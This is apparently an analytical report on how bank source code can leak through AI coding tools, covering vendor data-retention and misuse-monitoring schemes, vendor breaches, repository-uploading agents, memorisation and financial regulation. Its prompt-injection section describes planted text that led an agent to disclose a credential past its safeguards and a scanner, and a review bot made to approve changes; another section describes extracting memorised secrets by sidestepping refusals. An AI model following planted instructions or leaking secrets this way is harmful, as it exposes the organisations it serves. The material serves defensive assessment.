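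OpenAI was the first to respond with an alternative, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. It presented the system as a way to monitor for the same long-running misuse while still offering zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the plan with Anthropic's rule, which suited OpenAI because it was competing for the same customers. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let companies hold the required data in their own cloud accounts.

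Anthropic announced that plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It said it had worked with more than 100 customers, including an association whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large US banks. A public beta followed in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) presented the beta as a retreat from the June rule. The 30-day requirement remains the default for everyone who neither uses EFS nor has Anthropic's permission.

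In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications, an awkward concession after it had called retention essential. Its September announcement gave theft of enterprise customers' credentials as one reason for monitoring, and a thief with a bank's credentials would benefit from the same exemption, even if vetted banks are themselves unlikely to attack anyone. The temporary offer suggests that Anthropic considered the extra risk tolerable for a few months and a limited group. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company may change or withdraw the arrangement, so a bank cannot count on it being permanent.

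### Does code sent through Amazon Bedrock leave AWS?

In June, Anthropic and AWS gave customers contradictory answers about where retained data is kept. Anthropic wrote on its help page that data retained through Bedrock "stays in your AWS environment". AWS wrote in its launch post that once a customer opted in to retention, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

At the time, customers had good reason to believe AWS. Its documentation listed only one setting under which Fable 5 would run on Bedrock, "provider_data_share", and customers who chose it instructed AWS to retain their data and share it with the model developer, Anthropic.

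The terms have since changed. By late 2026, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS kept prompts and answers for the Fable models for up to 30 days within its own boundary and did not share them with Anthropic. Customers now choose a setting called "aws_review", and AWS describes the old setting as a legacy option that no longer causes any sharing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* now also states that retained data stays "in AWS". AWS's current documentation covers only present practice, so it does not show what happened to prompts that customers sent during those three days in June.

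The change from "your AWS environment" to "AWS" matters to a bank because data inside AWS's boundary is not necessarily in the bank's own account. When a request to a Fable model uses this setting, the bank's code does not go to Anthropic, but Amazon's staff may review the prompt, which they could not do under ZDR.

A bank can block this centrally with an AWS policy that prevents anyone in the organisation from choosing a retention setting other than "none". Bedrock then rejects requests to models that require retention. The setting applies separately in each AWS region. If the bank lets Bedrock route requests between regions, AWS stores any retained data in the region where it processed the request.

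### How the two monitoring systems work

EFS moves the stored data to the customer and leaves the monitoring with the provider. With all of its privacy options turned on, one request from the payments engineer would go through these steps:

1. The bank sets aside storage in its own cloud account, such as an Amazon S3 bucket, and sets the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
2. The agent sends its prompt, and the host processes it as usual.
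3. The provider transfers the prompt and answer to the bank's storage and keeps no copy.
4. Automated monitoring reads a rolling window of the stored traffic. It looks for signs of serious misuse across requests, including work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials.
5. If the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team retrieves it from the bank's storage or through an API.
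6. The bank's own staff investigate, using the prompts in their storage.

Anthropic runs the monitoring when customers buy from it directly. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within that provider's environment, according to Pogorelec. Microsoft Foundry was not supported when the beta opened.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers have to opt in separately to customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A bank that chose only the storage option could still have Anthropic staff reviewing flagged content. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the bank for storing and moving the data. Some features also stop working. Anthropic's batch interface refuses new jobs, and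 its hosted agent service does not run. Customers who use their own keys with the strongest models lose structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format that other software can read.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also separates storage from monitoring, but OpenAI's staff learn more about what the monitoring finds. A customer with ZDR keeps its prompts and answers in storage that it controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems examine related interactions together, and if they find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but none of the content. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and may share content with OpenAI to appeal.

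In August, OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Under its current terms, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing keeps content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Private Retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
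| Who stores prompts and answers | Customer | Customer | OpenAI |
| What the software reads | A rolling window of prompts and answers | Related prompts and answers | Related prompts and answers |
| Who receives alerts | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Can provider staff read the content? | No | No, unless the customer shares it | Only if the law requires it |

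### Is customer-held storage still zero retention?

Before Anthropic's announcement, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy is different from abolishing it. Ordinary ZDR doesn't require anyone to keep a record of the engineer's session, but the new systems do, and the provider's software reads that record after the request is over. The Stack similarly observed that the final design still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

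Anthropic says that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This is true only in the narrow sense given in its documentation, where "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. OpenAI defines ZDR similarly, as a promise that OpenAI does not retain the content. By that definition, both vendors keep their promise even though a full copy exists. OpenAI calls storage on its own servers Private Retention, not ZDR.

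A copy in the bank's own account adds more risk for the other things that agents pick up than for the source code. The bank already holds that code, and the provider already had to read it to answer the request. But a failing test might print a database password or a customer's record into a prompt. Under ZDR, that data would disappear from the provider's systems, whereas the copy stays in a storage bucket with thousands of other sessions, where an intruder could search all of them. The bank would need to guard that bucket as carefully as its production systems.

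Under ordinary ZDR, an attacker who broke into the provider's systems could read code only while the model was processing it. With EFS, the monitoring software can read a longer stretch of past traffic, so an attacker who reached that software might be able to read more. Customer-managed keys do not remove this risk while monitoring is active, but they let the bank cut off the provider's access afterwards.

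Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the approach technically sound, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He argued that security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation, and that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He thought the hard part was checking that the system works as described. He also thought that ZDR shifts the work of investigating incidents to the customer, and that Private Safety Processing does not give the enterprise a forensic record.

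Banks may still prefer these systems to ordinary ZDR. Munish Kumar Sharma, security chief of Wells Fargo, welcomed EFS because the bank manages the storage and the keys for the logs, though his bank helped design the system, which gave him a reason to praise it. The stored sessions would also show which files an agent sent, which usage logs like those at JetBrains do not. A health organisation or a bank that must answer to an auditor might prefer having that record to having none.

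### When the law overrides the promise

Vendors' promises to delete data are subject to legal obligations. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for longer than 30 days if the law requires it, and Anthropic applies the same exception to its zero data retention (ZDR) and health-data arrangements. A court order to preserve evidence could therefore stop a vendor from deleting a bank's prompts, even if the bank had no part in the lawsuit. ZDR would limit the effect because the vendor would have little to preserve.

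US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it scans the images and files that customers upload and keeps flagged images for manual review, even under ZDR and without a court order. This should rarely affect source code, but OpenAI also scans any screenshots that an agent sends.

Storing data outside the United States gives limited protection from US government demands. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls in response to a valid legal order, wherever the data is stored. Keeping a French bank's logs in OpenAI's European region would therefore not by itself put them out of reach of a US warrant. The bank would get more protection from retention terms under which OpenAI keeps no logs.

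If a bank keeps months of agent sessions in its own account, a regulator or a court can demand them from the bank directly, and an opponent in a dispute over copied code could ask for them as evidence. A bank that adopts EFS therefore needs a schedule for deleting stored sessions and a plan for suspending deletion when a lawsuit begins.

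## By what routes has private code been exposed through AI tools?

A vendor can honour its contract and still expose a customer's code, because an intruder may get into its systems or its software may collect data that the customer was not told about. Independent researchers found most of the cases below, so the evidence often shows what an attacker could have taken, but only sometimes what anyone took.

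### Break-ins at the vendor

Code review bots make good targets because they have continuing access to many companies' code. On GitHub, a vendor registers its bot as an app and holds one private key for it. To review a change, the vendor's server uses the key to get a temporary access token for the customer's code. The tokens expire quickly, but anyone with the private key can get new ones for any customer for as long as the key works. A single flaw that exposes the key on the vendor's server can therefore expose every customer's code.

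*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes a flaw in CodeRabbit, one of the most widely installed code review bots on GitHub. Besides asking a language model for comments, the bot runs dozens of ordinary code-checking programs on proposed changes. CodeRabbit normally runs these programs in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of its systems, but one was running outside it. Nils Amiet, a researcher at the security firm Kudelski Security, used a change in a private test repository to run code on CodeRabbit's production server and obtained the credentials stored there. They included keys to the company's OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, its database password and the private key of its GitHub app.

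Amiet could use that private key to read and change any GitHub repository that customers had opened to the bot, including private ones. The figure of one million repositories is approximate because it comes from CodeRabbit's own count of the repositories it reviews. Amiet thinks this count probably includes some on GitLab and other services, which the GitHub key would not give access to. But some of the more than 80,000 accounts that had installed the bot may have given it access to repositories that it never reviewed.

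An attacker could have done more damage by altering code than by reading it. They could have slipped a change into a customer's payments code or replaced a software company's downloads with malware. ZDR would not have protected CodeRabbit's customers, because an attacker with the key would have reached their code through GitHub rather than through stored prompts.

Amiet's team confirmed that the key worked by trying it on only a couple of installations, to avoid disrupting the service. Kudelski reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company switched off the faulty program within an hour, replaced the credentials within three hours and moved the program into the sandbox within twelve. It then checked its other services and automated enforcement of the sandbox rule. Both companies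 published their accounts on 19 August 2025, seven months after the repair.

CodeRabbit's statement includes the line "No customer data was accessed", but the text below it reports only that an investigation found no evidence of access. An investigation can support only this weaker claim, because requests made with the genuine key would look much like the bot's own, and a search of the records might miss a careful thief.

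A second review bot, Qodo Merge Pro, had more than 15,000 installations. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes using a flaw in its server to obtain a key that gave administrator rights over the company's entire AWS account. Qodo fixed the flaw but did not replace the key. A few months later Amiet found a different flaw and obtained the same key, which still had administrator rights. An attacker could have taken over Qodo's cloud systems and then altered customers' repositories. Qodo had fixed all these flaws by October 2025.

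The free, open-source version of Qodo's bot had a related problem. Qodo blocked a list of dangerous settings, but Amiet got around the list, and did so again after Qodo added to it. Qodo then fixed the problem by switching off the underlying feature. A bank assessing a vendor after an incident should ask whether the vendor removed the cause and replaced every credential the flaw exposed, because a quick fix may do neither.

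The bank can also limit its exposure in advance. Both bots asked for read and write access to repositories, and both let the customer choose which ones to include. If a bank installed the bot on only ten repositories and the vendor's key leaked, the leak would directly expose at most those ten, though credentials left in their code could open others.

### Tools that copy the whole repository

The estimate that an agent sends about 1% of a repository per task assumes that the tool sends only the files the agent opens. In 2026 researchers found two coding agents sending, or trying to send, the whole repository.

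The first case involved xAI's Grok Build. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) reports tests in which an independent researcher recorded the tool's network traffic. The researcher planted a file with a unique marker in a repository and told the agent to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build still uploaded the entire repository, as a single file containing every tracked file and the full version history. The researcher rebuilt the repository from the captured upload and found the marker in it. A test on a second repository gave the same result.

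Even with a 12-gigabyte repository of random files, the tool had uploaded about 5 gigabytes when the researcher stopped it, while its traffic to the model came to only 192 kilobytes. An internal gateway that logs model calls, like the one at JetBrains, would probably have missed the upload because it went through a separate channel.

In another test, the agent read a file of fake passwords, and the tool sent them to xAI unmasked. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. That setting controlled whether xAI could train on the data, and the user had no obvious setting to control whether the data left the machine.

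cereblab lists what the tests did not prove, including that xAI trained on any of the code. They also do not show that every coding agent behaves this way. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude Code and Codex sent no copy of the repository in the same researcher's comparison. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but it hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

On 13 July 2026, xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its servers, without updating the software. The Hacker News points out that a later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could turn uploads back on the same way. The company said it had never stored code from enterprise teams with zero data retention (ZDR), and Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. xAI then published the tool's source code.

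xAI also said that it had respected users' choices when they disabled uploads, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. That is hard to square with the test of the "Improve the model" setting, unless xAI meant a separate privacy command. But when cereblab tested that command, it turned out to govern what xAI kept and not what the tool sent. Willison also quotes a user who ran the tool in a home directory and watched it upload login keys, a password manager's database and family photos and documents. That is one person's report, but it fits the behaviour that the tests captured.

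ZCode, a coding agent from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), attracted similar complaints two months later. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) describes how a developer freeing disk space found a 313-megabyte encrypted file that the tool had made. The file was a snapshot of a commercial project, and the record beside it listed 564 failed upload attempts. The snapshot held 42,411 files, and nearly 87% of its volume was Git data, including the project's full history of changes.

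ZCode encrypted each snapshot so that only Z.ai's servers could open it, and even the developer could not read the copy on the laptop. ferstar argues that this reveals the purpose, since a backup feature would have left the key with the user. The design shows that Z.ai could read whatever arrived, but it is weaker evidence of why the company wanted the snapshots. One of the two triggers was a feature called Repo Wiki, which, judging by its name, may have needed the code to write documentation, but the other fired before every prompt.

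*ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a developer's commercial project never left their machine because it exceeded a size limit, but a small public repository of 538 files did reach Z.ai's storage. A private repository under the limit would presumably have been uploaded too. Two settings that users could change did not stop the copying. The privacy policy covered the text, files and code that users sent in conversation, but not background copies of the whole workspace.

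Z.ai apologised on 21 September, published the tool's source code and released a version without the upload feature. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reports that the company had completed a security overhaul by 24 September. Z.ai also had two outside bodies check its storage. According to Stan's *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found it empty, and the security firm NSFOCUS found that the storage area no longer existed.

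These checks support Z.ai's claim that it deleted the data, but they were done too late to show who had read or copied it. The company says it never used the code for training. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the published source code, which contains only two commits (saved sets of changes) and so does not show how the upload feature developed or what it was for.

Both tools copied the version history, which can contain secrets that have been deleted from the current files. If an engineer at the bank committed a database password in 2023 and deleted it the next day, the history still contains it. The Hacker News advised Grok Build users to replace every credential in any tracked file or in the history.

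### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in something the tool will read, such as a bug report or a web page, and the tool follows it as if the user had written it. The damage depends on what the tool can access and do. A completion plug-in may suggest bad code, while an agent that can open files and post comments may leak a password.

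Microsoft's threat-intelligence team found such a weakness in the version of Claude Code that runs inside GitHub's automated builds. A temporary machine starts whenever someone reports a problem or proposes a change, and the agent reads the report and responds. The machine may also hold passwords and keys that the build needs. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually file a report on a public repository, so the agent reads text from strangers on a machine that may hold the company's credentials.

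Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox with the credentials removed, but the agent's separate tool for reading files ran outside that sandbox. In a laboratory test, Microsoft planted text that led the agent to read the Anthropic key stored on the machine and disclose it in a form that got past both the model's safeguards and GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the files in question on 5 May.

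The test exposed a key but no private code. A thief could have used the key to run up charges on the owner's Anthropic account. A build machine that also held a token for the company's repositories would have put the code at risk.

Microsoft began its research after seeing attackers try the technique in public against AI tools from several vendors. One attacker hid the instructions in a part of a report that a web browser does not display but the model still reads. Another posed as a user asking for a diagnostic feature, and the bot added malicious code to a documentation page. Microsoft believes this attacker was practising on a copy of a large open-source project before trying the real one.

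Prompt injection can also defeat banks' requirement that a second person approve each change to important software. In 2024 Amiet showed that planted text could make the free version of Qodo's bot post GitLab commands, such as one to approve a change, which GitLab then carried out with the bot's permissions. A junior employee or contractor could have used the bot to approve changes without the authority to do so. The risk extends beyond prompt text. According to Antipov, the GitSpawn attack, published in September 2026, used a specially prepared project to make several popular agents run commands before the engineer had typed anything.

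Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an automated workflow should never be able to do all three of the following: read untrusted text, access secrets or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. A bank's private repositories are harder to attack than public ones because strangers cannot file reports on them. But the bank's agents may still read web pages, documentation for outside libraries and messages forwarded from customers, any of which can contain text planted by an attacker.

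### What a model can remember from training

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts its training text better. If a passage is distinctive or appears often enough, the model may become able to reproduce it word for word, and someone else using the model could later receive it. A company that worries about its code "ending up in the model" usually means this route.

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, looked for personal data and credentials that models had memorised from public code. They expected models to refuse a direct request for someone's password, so they had a model write a program for a realistic task, such as managing employee records, and then write tests for it. Tests need sample data, and the team checked whether the data the model supplied was real.

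A second model screened out obvious placeholders. The team searched GitHub for each remaining value and kept those found between one and a hundred times, assuming that more common strings were unlikely to be anyone's real data. Two of the researchers then inspected the matching code to judge whether each value was real.

They ran this procedure on three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS) and two from DeepSeek, requesting 6,000 test cases from each. They confirmed an average of 92.6 leaks per model, or roughly 15 per thousand requests. The rates varied with the kind of data.

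| Kind of data | Confirmed leaks per 1,000 requests, OpenAI models | Confirmed leaks per 1,000 requests, DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 50.0 | 22.5 |
| Account or user name | 34.6 | 9.4 |
| Email address | 25.5 | 39.2 |
| Secret key | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Password | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| All 15 kinds | 17.6 | 13.3 |

Without the indirect step of asking for tests, the researchers recovered only 23% of the leaks that the full procedure had found. A model's refusal to reveal passwords on request is therefore weak evidence that it has not memorised any.

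Ge and colleagues call their count a conservative lower bound because owners may have removed some of the original code from GitHub since the models learned from it. But the count may be too high in some categories. There are only about 29,000 possible birth dates in the past 80 years, so a date the model had not memorised could easily match one in someone's code. Checking the surrounding code by hand can confirm that the date belongs to a real person, but not that the model had memorised it. A match on a long secret key is much better evidence of memorisation, since a model would almost never produce one by chance.

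The experiment also could not have detected private code in a model's output, because the researchers counted a value as a leak only if they found it on public GitHub. It shows that models memorise details from the public code they learn from, but it does not measure how often they reproduce code that customers have typed into a prompt.

Answering a prompt does not change a model's parameters. If a vendor keeps its promise not to train on customers' code, the model cannot memorise that code, and these leak rates do not apply to it. A model can still memorise company code that an engineer pasted into a personal account whose terms allow training, or that someone once published on GitHub by mistake.

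Private code can also be exposed if a company trains a model itself. A bank might fine-tune a model by continuing its training on the bank's own repositories, so that it learns the bank's conventions. Anyone who can use that model, including contractors and staff in other departments, might then be able to extract code they have no permission to read.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PrivCode*, propose a defence based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect a result. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ in one code snippet, and let *M* be the training procedure. For any set *O* of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

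Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ.

Including the snippet can make any result at most *e*^ε times as likely, apart from a small failure probability δ. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. The training method limits how much each snippet can change the model's parameters and then adds random noise.

Noise damages code more than it damages ordinary prose, since one wrong symbol can stop a program from running. PrivCode therefore works in two stages. A small model trains on the private code with noise added, then writes synthetic code. The method discards any output that fails to run or doesn't match the request that produced it. A larger model then trains on what remains, without noise. The privacy guarantee still holds because the larger model never trains on the private code.

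To test the protection, Liu and colleagues planted marked samples in the training data and tried to make the models reproduce them. Models trained without protection leaked up to 100% of the samples, while those trained with PrivCode at ε = 4 leaked none. On standard programming tests, PrivCode's models passed up to 9.2% more instruction-following tasks and up to 14.4% more code-completion tasks than models trained with other differentially private methods.

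At ε = 4, the formula allows a snippet to make a given result about 55 times as likely. This protects a long random key well, because an almost impossible guess is still almost impossible when it becomes 55 times as likely, but it gives much weaker protection to something guessable, such as a four-digit PIN. The guarantee also covers only one snippet at a time. If the bank's rule for rounding interbank fees appears in 20 snippets, the exponent in the formula can grow to 80, which makes the limit useless in practice. Business know-how tends to be spread across many files, so the method protects it less well than a password that appears once.

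The method also assumes that the descriptions of the code are public. A bank's description of its fraud checks may be nearly as sensitive as the code, so the bank would have to rewrite such descriptions before training on them.

### Credentials in published code

AI tools can also leak credentials by writing them into code that someone then publishes. An agent might put a working password into a script to make it run, and an engineer in a hurry might commit the script to a public repository. Criminals and automated scanners constantly search GitHub for exposed credentials.

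GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% from the year before. It found that AI-assisted commits leaked secrets at about twice the rate of human developers' commits. These figures come from *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident database with an AI-generated summary.

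The OECD entry describes the higher rate as harm caused by the AI tools, but the comparison alone cannot show that the tools caused it. AI-assisted commits may be larger, or come more often from new projects where developers are still setting up their keys. The tools may also attract less experienced programmers, who make more of these mistakes with or without AI.

The doubled rate probably does not explain the whole increase either. If no commits were AI-assisted in 2024 and the total number of commits stayed the same, about a third of all commits in 2025 would have to have been AI-assisted to raise the number of leaks by 34%. The actual share was very likely lower, and growth in total commits may account for much of the rest of the increase.

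GitGuardian's count covers public commits, but most of a bank's code is private. A password in a private repository becomes a problem as soon as some other route exposes the repository. If the bank's agents are writing more passwords into code, a stolen copy of that code gives the thief more ways into the bank's systems. Scanning private as well as public repositories for secrets reduces the damage from every route described here.

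### The GitHub theft, which needed no AI tool

In May 2026 a criminal group calling itself TeamPCP copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026). This was the largest confirmed theft of private code among these cases, and it did not involve an AI tool. The repositories contained proprietary source code, deployment scripts and internal configuration. The group offered them for sale on a criminal forum, reportedly for more than $50,000.

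The group had planted malware in a version of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, and a GitHub employee installed that version. The extension ran with the employee's permissions and collected the access tokens stored on the machine, which the thieves used to copy the repositories. The infected version appeared on 18 May. GitHub detected the breach the next day and replaced its critical credentials. It believes the theft did not affect customers' repositories.

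Neither a ban on hosted AI tools nor self-hosting would have prevented this. The extension succeeded because an engineer's machine can reach a great deal of private code, whatever tools are on it. AI coding plug-ins are also extensions and run in the same editor with the same access. Sophos reports that the group has also tampered with LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, so companies that run their own AI systems have to check their software suppliers as well.

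Sophos recommends keeping a list of approved extensions, using access tokens that expire quickly, and monitoring for unusual numbers of repositories being copied at once. A bank could apply all three to AI tools at little extra cost. The monitoring would also catch a thief using a review bot's key, provided the bank's GitHub logs record the bot's activity.

### Ranking the routes by documented harm

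The ranking below puts confirmed loss of private code first, and possible loss after it.

| Rank | Route | What the public record shows | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoned editor extension (no AI tool) | Thieves copied about 3,800 private repositories | Approved extensions; short-lived tokens |
| 2 | Tools that copy whole repositories | Grok Build uploaded entire repositories from users' machines; ZCode uploaded at least one public repository | Monitoring of outgoing traffic; testing a tool before approving it |
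| 3 | Credentials in published code | Nearly 29 million exposed in 2025, with an unknown share due to AI tools | Scanning code before it is committed |
| 4 | Break-ins at the vendor | Researchers could have reached up to a million repositories | Installing bots on few repositories; removing unused ones |
| 5 | Prompt injection | Researchers extracted a credential in a laboratory; attackers have tried it on public repositories | Microsoft's Rule of Two |
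| 6 | Memorisation | Models reproduced personal data and credentials from public code | A no-training contract; differential privacy for fine-tuning |

The 2023 incident in which Samsung engineers pasted code into ChatGPT would also rank near the top, because private code certainly left the company. The order of the third and fourth routes is debatable. Leaked credentials have the larger confirmed count, but many of them may be expired or trivial, and their owners can replace them. If the routes were ranked by the damage one incident could do, break-ins at vendors would come first, since a single key could have let a thief open and alter tens of thousands of customers' repositories.

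For a bank, the order depends on its contract and on who uses the tools. The Grok Build tests used a consumer login. A bank that allows only business accounts with ZDR would face less risk from this route if xAI's statement about its enterprise customers is true, but outsiders cannot check it.

The public record is also skewed towards what outsiders can test. A researcher can capture traffic on a personal laptop or attack a bot through a trial account, but cannot see whether an employee of a model developer read a customer's prompts. Vendors can investigate further, but they publish only their conclusions. Nobody outside xAI knows how many people's repositories it received or how long it kept them.

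Companies that lose code often have little reason to disclose it. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a bank that lost only source code might tell its regulator and nobody else, and a vendor might tell only the customers affected. Some victims would not know their code had been taken. The thieves who stole GitHub's repositories advertised them because they wanted to sell them, but someone who copied a bank's code to search it for flaws would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

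## What must banks and insurers control when code goes to a vendor?

A bank that loses only source code may never have to tell the public, but it still answers to its supervisors for how it chose and controlled the vendor. The main financial rules in the EU, the US, the UK and Singapore do not forbid banks to send code to outside suppliers, but they set conditions that get stricter the more a bank depends on the supplier. Regulators wrote most of these rules with customer data and critical systems in mind, so it takes some work to see how they apply to source code.

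### How DORA treats source code

The main EU law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. It regulates information and communication technology (ICT) services, which Article 3(21) defines as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" on an ongoing basis. Lawmakers made the definition broad to keep pace with technology (DLA Piper, 2025). It clearly covers hosted coding agents and review bots.

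DORA mentions source code only in Article 25, in a list of security tests, but its general terms still protect code. *Article 3, Definitions, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* defines an "information asset" as a collection of information "worth protecting", which would include a bank's repositories. Under Article 28(7), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a bank must be able to end a contract if the supplier shows weaknesses in keeping data confidential, expressly including non-personal data.

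A more detailed standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), does mention source code. Article 16 requires banks to test their code by examining it and by running it, and to fix the flaws they find. They must also protect the code's integrity, meaning that nobody should be able to alter it without authorization. A review bot could help with the testing, but one with write access also gives an intruder a new way to alter the code.

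The duty to keep code secret comes mainly from other articles of the same regulation. Under Article 14, a bank must prevent and detect leaks, transfer information securely to outside parties, and have confidentiality agreements that suit its needs. Under Article 13, it must document all its network connections and data flows. A bank that approved Grok Build without finding its separate upload channel would have failed to meet the Article 13 requirement.

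Article 16 also limits what customer data test files can expose. Development and test systems may store customer data only if the bank has anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised it, except for approved tests of limited duration. If a failing test prints a real customer's record and an agent sends it to a vendor, the bank may already have broken this rule by storing the record there.

The Commission also considered encrypting data "in use", which would hide the data from the host during processing. Recital 9 of the regulation calls for this only where the bank's risk assessment supports it, and allows other safeguards where it is too complex or not feasible. An ordinary hosted model can only process readable text, so requiring such encryption without exceptions would have come close to banning hosted AI tools.

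### Suppliers, subcontractors and exit plans

Article 28(4) requires the bank to assess the contract's risks before signing, including the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier, and to check that the supplier is suitable. A bank whose editor, review bot and office chatbot all run on one developer's models may depend on that developer more than its vendor list suggests. Under Article 28(3), the bank must also keep a register of all its ICT contracts, which its supervisor can ask to see. Cheap tools are not exempt, so the register should include a coding assistant that a team buys on a company card.

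The heaviest duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", which Advisera's *DORA Chapter 1 Article 3* defines as one whose disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. The bank must tell its supervisor in good time about a planned contract for such a service, and Article 28(8) requires a tested exit plan.

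An exit plan for a coding tool involves less data recovery than one for, say, a payments processor, because the bank still has its repository. But the bank could lose overnight a tool that its engineers rely on, as Amazon's cloud customers found with Fable 5 in June 2026. A realistic plan would name a second, already approved tool and include a test that engineers can ship an urgent fix with it or with no AI.

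DORA's rules on subcontractors matter because several companies may handle one prompt. Article 30(2) requires the contract to name the countries where the supplier and its subcontractors provide the service and process data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also say whether the supplier may subcontract it, and on what conditions. If a tool lets engineers choose among models from several developers, the contract may need to give these details for each model.

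Buying through a reseller complicates this. *3551*, a question submitted to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, concerns whether a firm that has a contract with the distributor also needs a DORA-compliant contract with the company that provides the service. The question is about services that another financial firm created, but a bank that buys a coding tool through an online marketplace has a similar problem. The safe course is to make sure the company handling the code has accepted the required terms, either directly or through the reseller.

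### What changed in 2026

DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the largest suppliers directly. On 18 November 2025, the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, published their first list of critical providers, compiled partly from the registers that financial firms keep (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). The list had 19 companies (HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*). It included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*), but no specialist AI developer.

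Supervision was due to begin in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, a small team for 19 companies of this size, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the authorities' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. The case for supervising suppliers grew stronger in June, when the first annual DORA report attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). That figure covers every kind of technology supplier and is not specific to AI tools or code leaks.

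Regulators signalled at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 that DORA's oversight could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) linked this to the industry's growing dependence on technology from outside suppliers. The authorities had not designated any such company at that point.

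Under Article 31(12), financial firms may use a designated critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries, so this would not shut them out. Even if regulators supervised a vendor directly, Article 28(1) would still make the bank fully responsible for complying with the law, whichever suppliers it uses.

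### Banks in the United States

The US has no single law like DORA. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the federal banking agencies set security standards for customer information, meaning records that contain customers' nonpublic personal information. A repository without such records falls outside that definition, but a bank must still control changes to systems that handle customer information. The bank must also carefully choose any supplier that can see customer information, require it by contract to protect that information, and monitor it where the risk warrants. Under these standards, a test file containing real customers' details needs more protection than the bank's fraud-scoring rules, even if the rules are worth more to a competitor.

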